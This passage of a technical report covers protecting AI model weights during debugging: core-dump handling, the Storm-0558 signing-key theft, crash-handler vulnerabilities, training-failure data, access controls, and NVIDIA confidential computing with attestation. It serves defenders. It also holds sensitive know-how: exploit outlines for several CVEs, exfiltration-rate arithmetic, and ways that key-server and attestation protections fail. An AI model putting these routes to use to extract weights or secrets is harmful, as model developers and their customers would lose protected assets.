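If core_pattern contains only a file name, the dump goes to the folder the job runs in. On a cluster, that folder may be on shared storage, because engineers often start jobs from a folder that every server can reach. With systemd-coredump, the dump goes to a system folder on the server's own disk, where systemd deletes it after a few days by default.

systemd-coredump analyses dumps of up to 32 GB by default and may store larger ones without analysing them, so operators shouldn't rely on this limit to keep a 125 GB shard off the disk. Telling it not to keep dumps is not enough either. To find out which functions were running, systemd first writes the memory to disk, then deletes the file. To prevent this, an operator has to set the maximum size for analysis to zero as well. According to systemd's *coredump.conf(5)*, the two settings together leave only a log entry.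 Engineers then learn that a program crashed but not where in the code.

By default, systemd-coredump lets people read dumps of programs that ran under their own personal accounts. Only administrators can read dumps of services that run under system accounts, as many model servers do. This can be inconvenient for the developers who have to fix the crash. Red Hat's *How to set permissions on a core captured by systemd-coredump?* answers customers who want to give application users and groups of developers access. Granting this access for a model server may let a whole team read any weights its dumps contain.

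A company with many servers may configure the handler to send every dump to central storage, where engineers can compare crashes. Storing dumps this way carries the same risks as keeping GPU core dumps in log storage. If the company's engineers can't explain a crash, a vendor's support desk may ask for the dump. Apport and ABRT, a similar tool that comes with Fedora, can also prepare reports for outside developers. Once a vendor has a dump, the vendor's access rules determine who can read it.

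### The signing key that Storm-0558 stole

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Several sources link the group to the Chinese government.

Storm-0558 had obtained a key that Microsoft issued in 2016 for signing login tokens, which services use to identify users. The group could use the key to forge tokens for consumer accounts. A separate flaw in Microsoft's software let the group use the same tokens to open business and government mailboxes.

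In Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), published that September, the company gave this account of the theft:

1. In April 2021, a system that signed consumer tokens crashed and produced a crash dump.
2. Microsoft's software should have removed sensitive data from the dump, but a timing error left the key in it. A check for leaked keys missed it.
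3. Staff moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which had internet access. Another scan missed the key there.
4. Storm-0558 took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment.

Microsoft called a crash dump the "most probable mechanism" by which the attacker obtained its signing key, but said it had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough.

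On March 12, 2024, Microsoft corrected its September account, saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It also said the timing error affected only whether the dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the key was in it. The September account had described moving the dump as part of the standard debugging process. Microsoft now said only that its rules had not prohibited such a move in the past, and that they do today.

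Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still that operational errors let the key leave the secure environment, and that Storm-0558 then accessed it in a debugging environment through an engineer's account.

The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concludes, however, that Microsoft does not know how or when the group obtained the key. Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider or a quantum computer was involved. It had no evidence or logs showing that the key was ever in a crash dump or was stolen through one. Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that its September account was inaccurate but corrected the public version only four months later, after repeated questions from the Board.

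The Board confirmed that Storm-0558 was in Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. Microsoft believes that when it bought Affirmed Networks, a telecommunications software company, the group had already compromised the device of an engineer there. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate login details, and the group captured a login token and used it to enter the network. But Microsoft has no direct evidence that connects this intrusion with the key. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, judged that the crash dump theory had gone from "most probable" to "theoretically possible".

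### What follows for model weights

If the September account is right, Microsoft staff moved the key out of the isolated production network during ordinary debugging, after the automatic removal of secrets and the scans had failed, so Storm-0558 never had to enter that network. The group may also have had the key for two years before anyone noticed, and by then the logs were gone.

Software that scans for leaked keys would be even less likely to detect weights, because keys and passwords often have known formats, whereas weights in a dump look much like a program's other data. However, a cap on outgoing data hinders the theft of a 125 GB shard far more than the theft of a signing key, which is a few kilobytes at most.

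Microsoft's current rule against taking crash dumps out of production doesn't depend on recognising what is in them. But it means engineers have to study crashes inside the production network, which requires debugging tools there and more people with access. An operator could reduce the need for both by allowing a short text report of the functions that were running, and nothing else, to leave the network.

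If the September account is wrong, the key was stolen some other way, and the intrusion is not evidence that anyone has stolen a secret through a crash dump. It still shows how hard such a theft is to rule out afterwards, because Microsoft's old rules allowed dumps to leave the production network and its logs did not go back far enough to show who had opened them. A company that suspected a theft of weights would have the same problem unless it had recorded every dump, every copy and every person who opened one.

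Given the Board's finding, defenders should treat the crash dump as a plausible but unconfirmed route and should not cite Storm-0558 as an example.

### Flaws in the crash handlers

Crash handlers have to decide who may read a dump, and attackers can exploit mistakes in that decision. Qualys' May 2025 advisory, *Local information disclosure in apport and systemd-coredump*, describes a flaw in Apport (CVE-2025-5054) and another in systemd-coredump (CVE-2025-4598).

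Both flaws concern SUID programs, which run with the rights of their owner, often an administrator, rather than those of the user who starts them. Ordinary users should not be able to read these programs' crash dumps, but a user could crash one and put another process in its place before the handler checked whose dump it was. The handler would then give the user access to the original program's memory. Qualys demonstrated this on a program that checks passwords and obtained password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to recover by guessing.

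To exploit either flaw, an attacker needs an account on the server. For the Apport flaw, they must also be able to create namespaces, the Linux feature that separates containers from one another. Galland works on security at Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu. In *Apport local information disclosure vulnerability fixes available* (2025), Galland rates the severity of both flaws at 4.7 out of 10 and says that leaked password hashes have limited practical impact.

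That assessment seems too mild for systemd-coredump. Late in its research, Qualys found a second attack on it, which targets services that start with administrator rights and then switch to a user's account. An ordinary user could crash such a service and read data left over from before the switch. Qualys recovered half of the private key that a server uses to prove its identity to people logging in. A later message on the oss-sec mailing list described this attack as even easier than the first, which was already quick to carry out by then.

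To fix the flaw, the handlers now always check whether Linux marks a process as "dumpable" before they let an ordinary user read its dump. The kernel can also give the handler a reference to the exact process that crashed, so the handler can detect a substitute. Van der Waa (2025) reported that a kernel developer had added this feature to all stable Linux versions. Operators who could not update immediately could turn off dumps for SUID programs and for services that give up administrator rights, but then they could not investigate crashes in those programs.

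A model server usually isn't a SUID program and doesn't run under an attacker's account, so neither flaw would normally expose its dumps. The greater concern is passwords and login keys, which may help an attacker become an administrator.

Researchers have since found more serious flaws in ABRT, which processes crashes with administrator rights:

| Disclosed | Software | What someone with an ordinary account could do | Remedy |
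|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Apport and systemd-coredump | Read memory from some privileged programs | Update the handler and kernel |
| December 2025 | ABRT (CVE-2025-12744) | Become an administrator | Update ABRT or turn it off |
| May 2026 | Linux kernel (CVE-2026-46333) | Read files that privileged programs had open; later attacks gave administrator rights | Update the kernel and restart |
| August 2026 | ABRT (a chain of five bugs) | Become an administrator | Update ABRT or turn it off |

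OSV's *CVE-2025-12744* (2025) gives a severity of 8.8 to the December flaw, in which ABRT inserted a user's text into a system command without checking it properly. Telekom Security's *ABRTraryRoot* (2026) describes the chain of five bugs, which Deutsche Telekom's security testers found with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. On Fedora 44, their attack took less than 90 seconds, and none of the system's extra protections stopped it. Red Hat dropped ABRT starting with RHEL 9. Telekom Security advises anyone who doesn't strictly need ABRT to turn it off, and suggests that Fedora users switch to systemd-coredump.

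The May 2026 kernel flaw concerns ptrace, not a crash handler. According to Canonical's *CVE-2026-46333 (ssh-keysign-pwn) Linux kernel vulnerability mitigations* (2026), a user could briefly inspect a privileged program as it exited. An attacker in a container could get information only from that container. Qualys' *CVE-2026-46333* (2026) reports that other researchers had already used the flaw to gain administrator rights, and advises operators to replace login keys on servers where untrusted users had accounts. Until a fixed kernel was available, Canonical recommended blocking the attack by raising ptrace_scope to 2, which lets only administrators use debuggers.

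## Training clusters: how much engineers need these tools

Keeping people out of GPU memory hinders engineers more on a training cluster than on an inference node, because training jobs fail every few hours and engineers keep changing the code. Published accounts from Meta, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Google suggest that the effect is still modest. Engineers resolve most failures with metadata such as error codes, timings and stack traces, which list the functions a program was running. Wrong numbers are the main exception, because software has to work on the real weights to trace them, though it rarely has to show the weights to anyone.

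### How often training jobs fail

Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3 language model on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the job stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, but the other 419 were unexpected, almost eight a day. The GPUs exchange results at every step, so a single failed GPU can stop the whole job.

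GPU faults caused 268 of the 419 interruptions, or 64%. (The paper reports 58.7% because its table lists the largest entry, 148 interruptions, as 30.1% of the total instead of 35.3%.) Software bugs caused 54. Six came from silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Automated systems handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three required significant manual work.

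Bigger clusters fail more often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs that had 17 failures in 55 days, or about 0.6 a day per thousand GPUs. The rate for Llama 3 was about 0.5. At these rates, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 24 to 30 minutes. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, reports that ordinary training on about that many GPUs made progress only 44% of the time. Their new method raised this to 80% by restarting only the affected group of GPUs while the rest continue.

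### Sorting faults by the evidence that settles them

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest public breakdown, with 55,365 incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. In 9,582 of those incidents, staff stopped a job on purpose to change its code or data. The table covers the other 45,783.

| Fault | Share of failures | Evidence that usually settles it | Do people need to see memory contents? |
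|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes and other explicit errors | 86.7% | Error codes, logs, hardware tests | Rarely |
| Hangs | 12.0% | Stack traces, records of communication between GPUs | No |
| Slowdowns | 1.0% | Timings, hardware utilisation | No |
| Invalid values (NaN, "not a number") | 0.3% | Hardware tests, repeated runs with the same data | Sometimes |

The 0.3% underestimates how many faults involve wrong numbers, because some of these faults cause crashes and others only make the model slightly worse. The Llama 3 figures give a rough upper limit on how often engineers need memory contents. If they had needed them for every software bug and every case of silent corruption, that would be 60 of 419 interruptions, or 14%. The true share is probably much lower, since many software bugs leave a clear error message.

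Counting incidents also understates how much work the rare ones cause. ByteDance's system took an average of 93 seconds to recover from a CUDA error but 71 minutes from an invalid value. At those averages, the 148 invalid values would take about a third as much total recovery time as the 19,968 CUDA errors.

### Crashes, hangs and slow machines

ByteDance's system often gets a job running again without finding the exact cause of a crash. It checks error codes and hardware health, removes suspect machines and restarts the job. If the job fails again, the system goes back to an earlier version of the code. Going back to earlier code resolved 26 of 300 incidents in two production jobs on 9,600 GPUs. Engineers then had to find the bug, but could do so while training continued.

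Some of those bugs are the kind that engineers use core dumps to diagnose. In one month, ByteDance's largest jobs had 62 illegal memory accesses, 41 of them caused by faults in its engineers' code. The name of the faulty function can be enough to find such a mistake, as it was with the vLLM bug.

Hangs leave no error message, so ByteDance's system collects stack traces from all the processes in a job and groups identical ones. Most healthy machines are waiting at the same point. In one example, machine 15 was stuck in a data exchange and machines 12 to 14 were stuck waiting for their neighbours. The system removed all four and resumed training. This wastes some healthy machines, but engineers had spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing an earlier hang by hand. Meta diagnosed hangs in the Llama 3 run with PyTorch's flight recorder, which keeps a rolling record of stack traces and of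 communication between GPUs.

Slowdowns are harder to notice. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a job at Tencent on 4,096 GPUs that lost 23,758 GPU-hours to slowdowns, 7% of its computing time. Their system runs permanently on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs, records function names, timings and stack traces, and slows training by less than 2%.

At Alibaba, standard monitoring explained only 29.6% of slowdowns over nine months. Another 63% required separate experiments, and 7.4% remained unexplained. These percentages are consistent with a sample of just 27 cases. *EROICA* (Guan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that profiles every GPU in a job for about 20 seconds when training slows down. The system calculates how long each function held up training and how heavily that function used the hardware, which reduces about 3 GB of profiling data per GPU to 30 KB.

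Alibaba has used the system for a year and a half on clusters totalling about 100,000 GPUs. It found the cause of 78 of 80 serious slowdowns that the older tools could not diagnose. In a job on 3,400 GPUs, for example, 40 GPUs spent unusually long exchanging data, and one of them had much lower bandwidth than the rest because its network card had failed.

These systems store metadata, but some of them read memory to get it. ByteDance and Tencent both use py-spy, which gets a Python program's stack trace by reading the process's host memory. It needs the same ptrace permission as a debugger, so the strictest ptrace setting would block it. An operator can give that permission to a fixed, reviewed service instead of to individual engineers.

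### Wrong numbers and silent hardware errors

In one ByteDance job on about a thousand GPUs, an alarm went off after 3,000 steps because the gradients, the values that determine how training adjusts the weights, looked abnormal. Experts spent five days rerunning the job with different settings and made no progress. The cause was a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on which of two operations finishes first. It corrupted a few rows of one weight table when the input contained a rare pattern of tokens, and the error spread to other GPUs.

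Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpGuard*, built a tool for such cases, which works as follows:

1. Engineers run the suspect job and a reference version from the same starting point, with random choices fixed so that the two should match exactly.
2. After each major operation, the GPU calculates a short fingerprint of the tensors involved.
3. The tool compares the two lists of fingerprints and reports the first operation at which they differ.

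OpGuard stores fingerprints of tensors because saving complete tensors would add too much overhead. It has helped diagnose 20 production bugs, cutting diagnosis time from days to minutes.

Silent hardware errors also require this kind of comparison. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and reports that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of such GPUs. Many fail only on particular data. When the researchers repeated the work that had exposed each fault, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts.

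Their diagnosis system therefore replays the real job from its checkpoint with the original data. The two halves of the cluster do the same work, and the system compares hashes (short fingerprints) of the tensors that pass between groups of layers. Once it has narrowed the fault to a few machines, it compares hashes of every intermediate tensor on those machines. ByteDance has used it in 40 incidents. Training resumes within an hour, whereas diagnosis used to take days.

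Google also checks its TPUs for hardware corruption during training. In the training run described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the system repeated about 0.25% of steps because their results looked suspicious, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption. It compared checksums from each chip to find faulty chips within minutes, a task that could take many hours on earlier runs.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports 18 such incidents at ByteDance in 35 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days.

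All of these tools need access to real tensors, and often to a real checkpoint, but the engineers who use them mostly see hashes and function names. A short hash cannot contain a large tensor, but it can reveal a very small one. A weight stored in two bytes has only 65,536 possible values, so someone who gets the hash of a single weight could find its value by trying them all. An operator should therefore set in advance which tensors the tool covers.

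### The case for broad access

Diagnosis can leave thousands of GPUs idle. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, an idle hour costs about $33,000 on Llama 3's 16,384 GPUs and $200,000 on 100,000 GPUs. Developers have made other parts of recovery much faster, for example by keeping recent checkpoints in host memory, so diagnosis now accounts for a larger share of the delay. *SCOUT* (2026) describes diagnosis as the emerging bottleneck. Requiring engineers to ask for access first, or to move the problem to another machine, extends the delay.

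Some faults are also hard to reproduce. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss, a measure of the model's error, jumped in runs 1 and 2, but runs 3 and 4 went normally. It jumped again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, at different steps. If engineers are not allowed to inspect a job while the fault is present, they may have to wait a long time for it to return.

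Training code changes too fast for testing to catch every bug. During ten days of one ByteDance job on 1,000 GPUs, engineers started or restarted training 28 times, in some cases to add faster GPU functions or adjust the algorithm. Some bugs also appear only at full scale. A security team that reviews every debugging tool in advance may not know which one engineers will need for the next bug.

### The case against broad access

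Broad access exposes the weights throughout training, which can take months. A model is useful well before training ends. A thief who copies the weights two-thirds of the way through gets most of the benefit of the computing done so far, and the developer may still need months of further training and tests before release.

A training cluster also contains more copies of the weights than an inference node. To recover quickly, ByteDance's system saves each GPU's shard of the model in host memory at every step, backs it up on another machine, and uses local disks as a further storage tier. Someone with administrator rights on one server can therefore read shards that belong to other servers.

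Attackers can target any engineer with debugging rights and use the stolen account on any day of the run, even though the engineer may need those rights only occasionally. The Llama 3 run had three interventions in 54 days, which would not justify giving a large team permanent access to memory. RAND's benchmark for stopping insiders allows at most 50 people direct access.

The published failure data support giving engineers narrow permanent access and a fast way to get more. Idle GPUs justify speeding up diagnosis, but the systems that did this most successfully relied on automatic collection and comparison. The engineers who spent five days on the race condition could rerun the job freely and still did not find it, because they were comparing overall results that gave little indication of where the error began.

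### Testing the compromises on real faults

A copy of the program with random weights should reproduce many of ByteDance's illegal memory accesses. One cause that Wan and colleagues mention, a GPU function that mishandles texts of different lengths, does not depend on the weights. The race condition depended on which tokens appeared in the input, so a copy with random weights might have reproduced it too if the engineers ran it on the real training data.

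Developers can also test more before a run starts, when the weights are still random and worthless to a thief. *TTrace* (2025) compares a training program with a trusted reference version. In its example, a bug became visible in the loss only after 4,000 steps. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes automatic checks that caught 18 of 20 silent training errors reproduced from real cases.

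Random weights work much less well for finding defective GPUs. ByteDance has a quick test that runs a small reference model with preset weights on each machine and checks for incorrect results. It finds some faulty machines, but others fail only on the real job's data. Performance problems can also disappear if the test program differs too much from the original. Alibaba's engineers often could not see their customers' code, so they used similar open models instead. Reproducing a slowdown took them days to months.

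Dumps without memory suit the 41 illegal memory accesses that came from ByteDance's own code, but they can mislead when hardware is at fault. In one case, a program divided each token's number by the vocabulary size and kept the remainder, so that the number always matched a real token. A defective GPU calculated a remainder wrongly, and the next function crashed when it looked up a token that did not exist. A dump without memory would point to the lookup function, whose code was correct. A full dump would also show the out-of-range token number, a strong sign of a hardware fault. The program could record that number without a full dump by logging the largest token number before each lookup.

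Whether it is practical to require a second person's approval for time-limited access depends on how often engineers need that access. If each of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions had required a ten-minute wait for approval, the total delay would have been 70 hours, or 5.4% of the 54 days. For the three that required significant manual work, it would have been half an hour. Automatic recovery therefore has to work without approval, and a second person needs to be on call at night. Approval doesn't stop an engineer from copying weights during the session, so the operator also needs to record the session and limit outgoing data.

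**Encrypted dump storage** is most useful for a fault that may not recur. The driver can pass a GPU core dump to a command, which could encrypt it before it reaches the disk. Engineers would first study a version of the dump without memory contents and request the key to the full dump only if that wasn't enough. But a dump is often taken too late to explain wrong numbers. In the race condition, most GPUs already held corrupted tensors by the time the loss changed, so a dump wouldn't have shown where the corruption started. Encryption also doesn't protect against someone who is allowed to use the key.

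**Limits on outgoing data** interfere little with diagnosing slow machines if the analysis runs inside the protected network. Alibaba's system needed about 100 MB of summaries from 3,400 GPUs to diagnose the failed network card, but the result fits in a few lines of text. Sending all the summaries out would weaken the limit. Tencent's system produces 2.7 KB per GPU per step. With 10,000 GPUs and an assumed ten seconds per step, a stream that size could carry the 1 TB example model out in a little over four days.

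Training can also require large transfers between sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several data centres at once, and a low cap on transfers between them would have stopped the run. An operator that trains this way has to treat the sites as one protected network and cap only the data that leaves it.

### What developers say they do

AI companies describe their access controls only in general terms. In June 2024, OpenAI said that access to sensitive resources, including model weights, requires approval from several people and expires unless someone renews it, and that its research systems can connect only to approved internet services. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it requires two people to authorise access to weights, restricts which programs staff can run on their computers, and limits the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold weights.

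These measures include two of the compromises above: time-limited access with approval, and limits on outgoing data. But neither company explained how its rules apply to an engineer who has to debug a failing job. Anthropic's security standard at the time also excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it was meant to stop. It defined them as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Engineers who debug training jobs would usually fit that definition.

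Meta's engineers could switch on heavier tracing during the Llama 3 run by changing a setting, without restarting the job or releasing new code. This saves time, but it also lets someone with access to the settings change what the cluster records, so those changes need the same review as launch settings. At Alibaba, a separate container with extra rights measures the hardware and passes the results to the customer's container, so the customer's container doesn't need those rights.

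### AI agents as debuggers

AI tools already help diagnose training jobs. In the best-documented case, an AI coding tool worked from a profiler's results and did not control a debugger. An Alibaba customer was training a robotics model on 128 GPUs when the job hung. Guan and colleagues' profiler found a single process stuck loading data. The customer gave this finding and the relevant code to the coding tool, Cursor, which was running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5.

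Cursor found that a line added for debugging tried to print one element of an array split over several GPUs. This started a data exchange that the other processes never joined, so the job hung. Cursor then wrote a fix, and training resumed. Alibaba now sends its system's output directly to an AI assistant, which can correct simple bugs automatically. Guan and colleagues report that the AI's diagnosis is right only in some cases but gives useful hints in most. Newer models would probably do better.

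The customer's AI tool needed only a function name, a description of what each process was doing, and the code. An agent that can run commands on a training server has far more access. It gets the permissions of the account it runs under, so it can attach CUDA-GDB or turn on core dumps if that account can. As with profiling data, what the agent reads may then go to another company. Operators can avoid this by giving agents profiler summaries and code, and by requiring a person's approval before they use any tool that reads memory.

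## NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which blocks these tools

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode prevents a server's owner from accessing GPU memory. It also stops CUDA-GDB, GPU core dumps and Nsight from working, even for the customer whose model is running. It does not stop other software in the customer's virtual machine from copying the weights.

NVIDIA introduced the mode with its Hopper-generation H100 GPU and extended it to the Blackwell generation. The mode suits a company that runs its model on hardware it doesn't control, such as rented cloud GPUs or a customer's servers.

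### How the mode shuts out the server's owner

Cloud companies divide a physical server into virtual machines with a program called a hypervisor, which can normally read the memory of every virtual machine. Protection therefore has to start with the server's main processor. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor cannot obtain. NVIDIA's mode works only with one of these technologies. The hypervisor assigns one or more whole GPUs to the confidential virtual machine, and no other virtual machine can use them.

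The GPU sets aside most of its device memory (for example, 90%) as a protected region, and a firewall blocks the host from reading it. The weights in this region are unencrypted, so the GPU can calculate at full speed. On the H100, the memory chips are in the same package as the GPU, and NVIDIA considers this memory safe from everyday physical attack tools.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly. To load weights, the driver inside the virtual machine encrypts them and places them in a shared buffer that the host can see. The GPU fetches the encrypted data, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into the protected region. The same steps protect data going from the GPU to the virtual machine. Blackwell GPUs with a compatible processor can instead encrypt the connection, which makes the shared buffer unnecessary.

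*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two more hardware routes that the mode closes. Data-centre servers contain a small management computer that technicians use to control the machine remotely. With the mode on, this computer gets only basic health data from the GPU. The mode also disables JTAG, an interface for testing chips.

NVIDIA does not try to stop sophisticated physical attacks, and the server's owner can always cut the power.

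### Who can still reach the weights

The protection surrounds the whole virtual machine, so an administrator of that machine can still read its host memory, create host core dumps and attach an ordinary debugger to the CPU part of a program. Code inside the model's process can also still copy weights out of device memory with cudaMemcpy. The GPU encrypts them for the transfer, and the driver decrypts them on arrival.

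In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) describe loading a modified encryption library into a CUDA program inside a confidential virtual machine with an H100. The library recorded the program's encryption operations, including the keys that protect transfers to and from the GPU. This is consistent with NVIDIA's design, which trusts the software in the virtual machine, so an operator has to restrict that software separately.

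### Off, on and devtools

The mode has three settings. The third, devtools, lets engineers debug and profile programs that will run with the mode on.

| | Off | On | Devtools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | Available, by default only to administrators | Disabled in hardware | Available |
| Nsight | Works | Nsight Systems blocked; Nsight Compute has no counters to read | Works |
| CUDA-GDB and GPU core dumps | Work | Not supported | Supported |
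| Protection from the server's owner | None | Firewalls and encrypted transfers | Encrypted transfers, but not full protection |
| Attestation | Cannot show that the GPU is protected | Passes if firmware, driver and settings are as expected | Fails, and identifies the GPU as being in devtools mode |

Confidential computing mode turns off performance counters because they can leak information through side channels. In an operations guide, NVIDIA (2025) attributes the block on Nsight Systems to the mode's firewalls. NVIDIA says core dumps need devtools mode but doesn't explain what prevents them otherwise.

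Engineers still get some information about faults. When Gu and colleagues deliberately caused memory errors with the mode on, the GPU sent encrypted error reports to the driver in the virtual machine. Engineers can also time GPU functions from inside a program, although CUDA's usual event timers are unreliable in this mode.

NVIDIA's documents describe devtools differently. Its introduction to the mode on the H100 describes devtools as having "security protections disabled". Nertney and Mandakolathur write that all the encryption paths remain active and that only access to the performance counters changes. Their account is newer and more specific, so it is the better guide to whether transfers stay encrypted. But counter access can't be the only change, because devtools also allows Nsight Systems, which the firewalls otherwise block. The two descriptions are consistent if devtools keeps the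 encryption and relaxes at least some of the firewalls.

NVIDIA does not document whether the owner of the server can read device memory in devtools mode. Anyone allowed to debug the model inside the virtual machine can read that memory, so operators should treat devtools mode as unsuitable for valuable weights.

The host controls which setting is active, even though the mode is meant to protect against the host. A new setting takes effect only after a GPU reset, during which the firmware wipes device memory. Switching the mode off therefore can't expose weights that are already loaded, but the customer needs a way to check the setting before loading them again.

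### How a GPU proves which setting it uses

This check, called attestation, relies on a unique secret key that NVIDIA burns into each GPU at the factory. The GPU uses this key to certify a second key, which signs a report on the GPU's firmware and configuration. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of one component. A verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine NVIDIA GPU, that NVIDIA has not revoked its certificate, and that the hashes match NVIDIA's reference values.

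With the mode fully on, the driver accepts no work until the GPU is marked as ready. NVIDIA's attestation software can mark it after a successful check, but a user can also do so by hand. In devtools mode, the GPU is marked as ready automatically, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025). The ready state therefore doesn't prove that anyone has checked the GPU. To enforce attestation, a company can keep the weights encrypted and store the key elsewhere until the GPU passes the check.

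### A key server that checks before it releases the key

Suppose an AI company runs its model on a customer's server with eight Blackwell GPUs. The weights are on the server's disk in encrypted form. The company keeps the decryption key on its own key server, which releases the key as follows:

1. The customer turns the mode on and resets the GPUs, which wipes their memory.
2. The confidential virtual machine starts from a software image that the AI company has approved.
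3. The virtual machine collects a signed report from each GPU and another from the main processor, which covers the virtual machine itself.
4. The key server has the reports verified, for example by NVIDIA's attestation service. It requires all eight GPUs to be fully protected and the software to match the approved image.
5. If everything matches, it sends the key in a form that only this virtual machine can read.
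6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its own memory, and the driver sends them to the GPUs through the encrypted connection.

The key server must not rely on the virtual machine's message that the check succeeded, because modified software could send the same message. It should also put a fresh random number in each request and require that number in the signed reports, so that nobody can reuse an old report.

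Suppose a model stops responding and an engineer reboots the node in devtools mode to attach CUDA-GDB. The reset wipes the weights and the evidence of what went wrong. After the reboot, the driver accepts work, but attestation fails and the key server withholds the key for the weights. The engineer can use every debugging tool on the program if it runs with random weights, but would need an exception to the key server's rules to look for a fault that appears only with the real ones.

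This protection fails if the virtual machine saved the key or the decrypted weights to disk during an earlier session. The engineer could then load them in devtools mode without contacting the key server. The protection also fails if the key server checks only that the GPU is genuine and not which mode it is in.

The approved software includes a monitoring agent that runs with administrator rights inside the virtual machine. Its latest version contains malicious code that the company's review missed. Attestation passes because the software matches the approved image, so the key server releases the key. The agent can then read the key from host memory, or insert code into the model's process that copies the weights.

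The decryption key is easier to steal than the weights because it is only 32 bytes, which fits under any practical cap on outgoing data. Anyone with the key can decrypt every copy of the encrypted weights, including old backups. A host core dump could also expose the key if it happens while the key is in memory, so operators should disable these dumps in the virtual machine and have the program erase the key after loading.

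According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026), attestation is typically a single check at start-up. That is enough to establish the GPU's confidential computing setting, because changing it requires a reset. But the check is insufficient for the software in the virtual machine, because if the agent can update itself while running, only the old version has been checked.

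Operators can avoid much of this risk by collecting temperatures and other basic health data from outside the virtual machine, through the management computer. A monitoring agent that has to run inside the virtual machine should not have administrator rights or be able to update itself.

### What the mode costs in speed

For the same 2026 article, NVIDIA measured throughput, the number of tokens generated per second, with the mode on and off. The test ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, on HGX B300 hardware, which uses Blackwell Ultra GPUs. At one byte per weight, the model is too large for a single B300, so the test must have used several GPUs. Each answer was 1,024 tokens long. The table shows how much throughput fell with the mode on.

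| Simultaneous requests | Loss with 1,024-token inputs | Loss with 8,192-token inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 results are that good. The average loss is 3.9%. At that rate, a service that needs 10,000 GPUs without the mode would need about 400 more with it.

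The loss could be larger for some operators, because NVIDIA ran the baseline without an option in SGLang, the serving software, that can speed up communication between GPUs. NVIDIA also measured the delay before the first token of each answer, but the published table doesn't include it.

Most of the slowdown in confidential computing mode comes from encrypting the instructions that start each piece of GPU work. Programs that send many small pieces slow down more, so NVIDIA and SGLang's developers reduced the effect by grouping the pieces. The GPU still does arithmetic and accesses device memory as fast as it does with the mode off.

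Confidential computing mode can greatly slow transfers between host and device memory. NVIDIA measured about 4 GB per second on early H100 systems with the mode on. At that speed, filling the GPU's 80 GB takes 20 seconds, a small delay for a server that then runs for weeks. The slowdown is a bigger problem for a program that keeps some layers in host memory and sends them to the GPU for every token.

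### What independent researchers found

Much of the mode's software and firmware is secret, so outsiders can't check whether it works by reading the code. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, instead tested what an attacker who controls the host could observe of a single H100.

Researchers first read all 4.2 million positions in the memory window through which the host controls the GPU. With confidential computing mode off, 7.94% of the positions returned a value. Turning it on reduced that to 1,042 positions, while 99.78% returned zero. NVIDIA has not published what those 1,042 positions are for, and the researchers asked it to.

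They also found several leaks in the shared memory between the virtual machine and the GPU:

- The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor, but not their headers. A host can follow when commands arrive and sometimes work out their type.
- Transfers of 4,096 bytes through this processor take noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so their timing reveals something about their size.
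- When the GPU finishes wiping memory that a program has released, it sends an unprotected signal. A host could tamper with that signal, although it can't change the wiping commands, which are signed.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, adds that a host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

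None of these leaks exposes weights. Most reveal metadata, but less than a profiler trace contains. The researchers could not check the route the weights take, because it runs through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA driver. They saw the driver request encryption keys and inferred that it encrypts the weights. Their results support NVIDIA's claim that the firewall hides nearly all of the GPU from the host, but don't confirm that the weights are always encrypted in transit.

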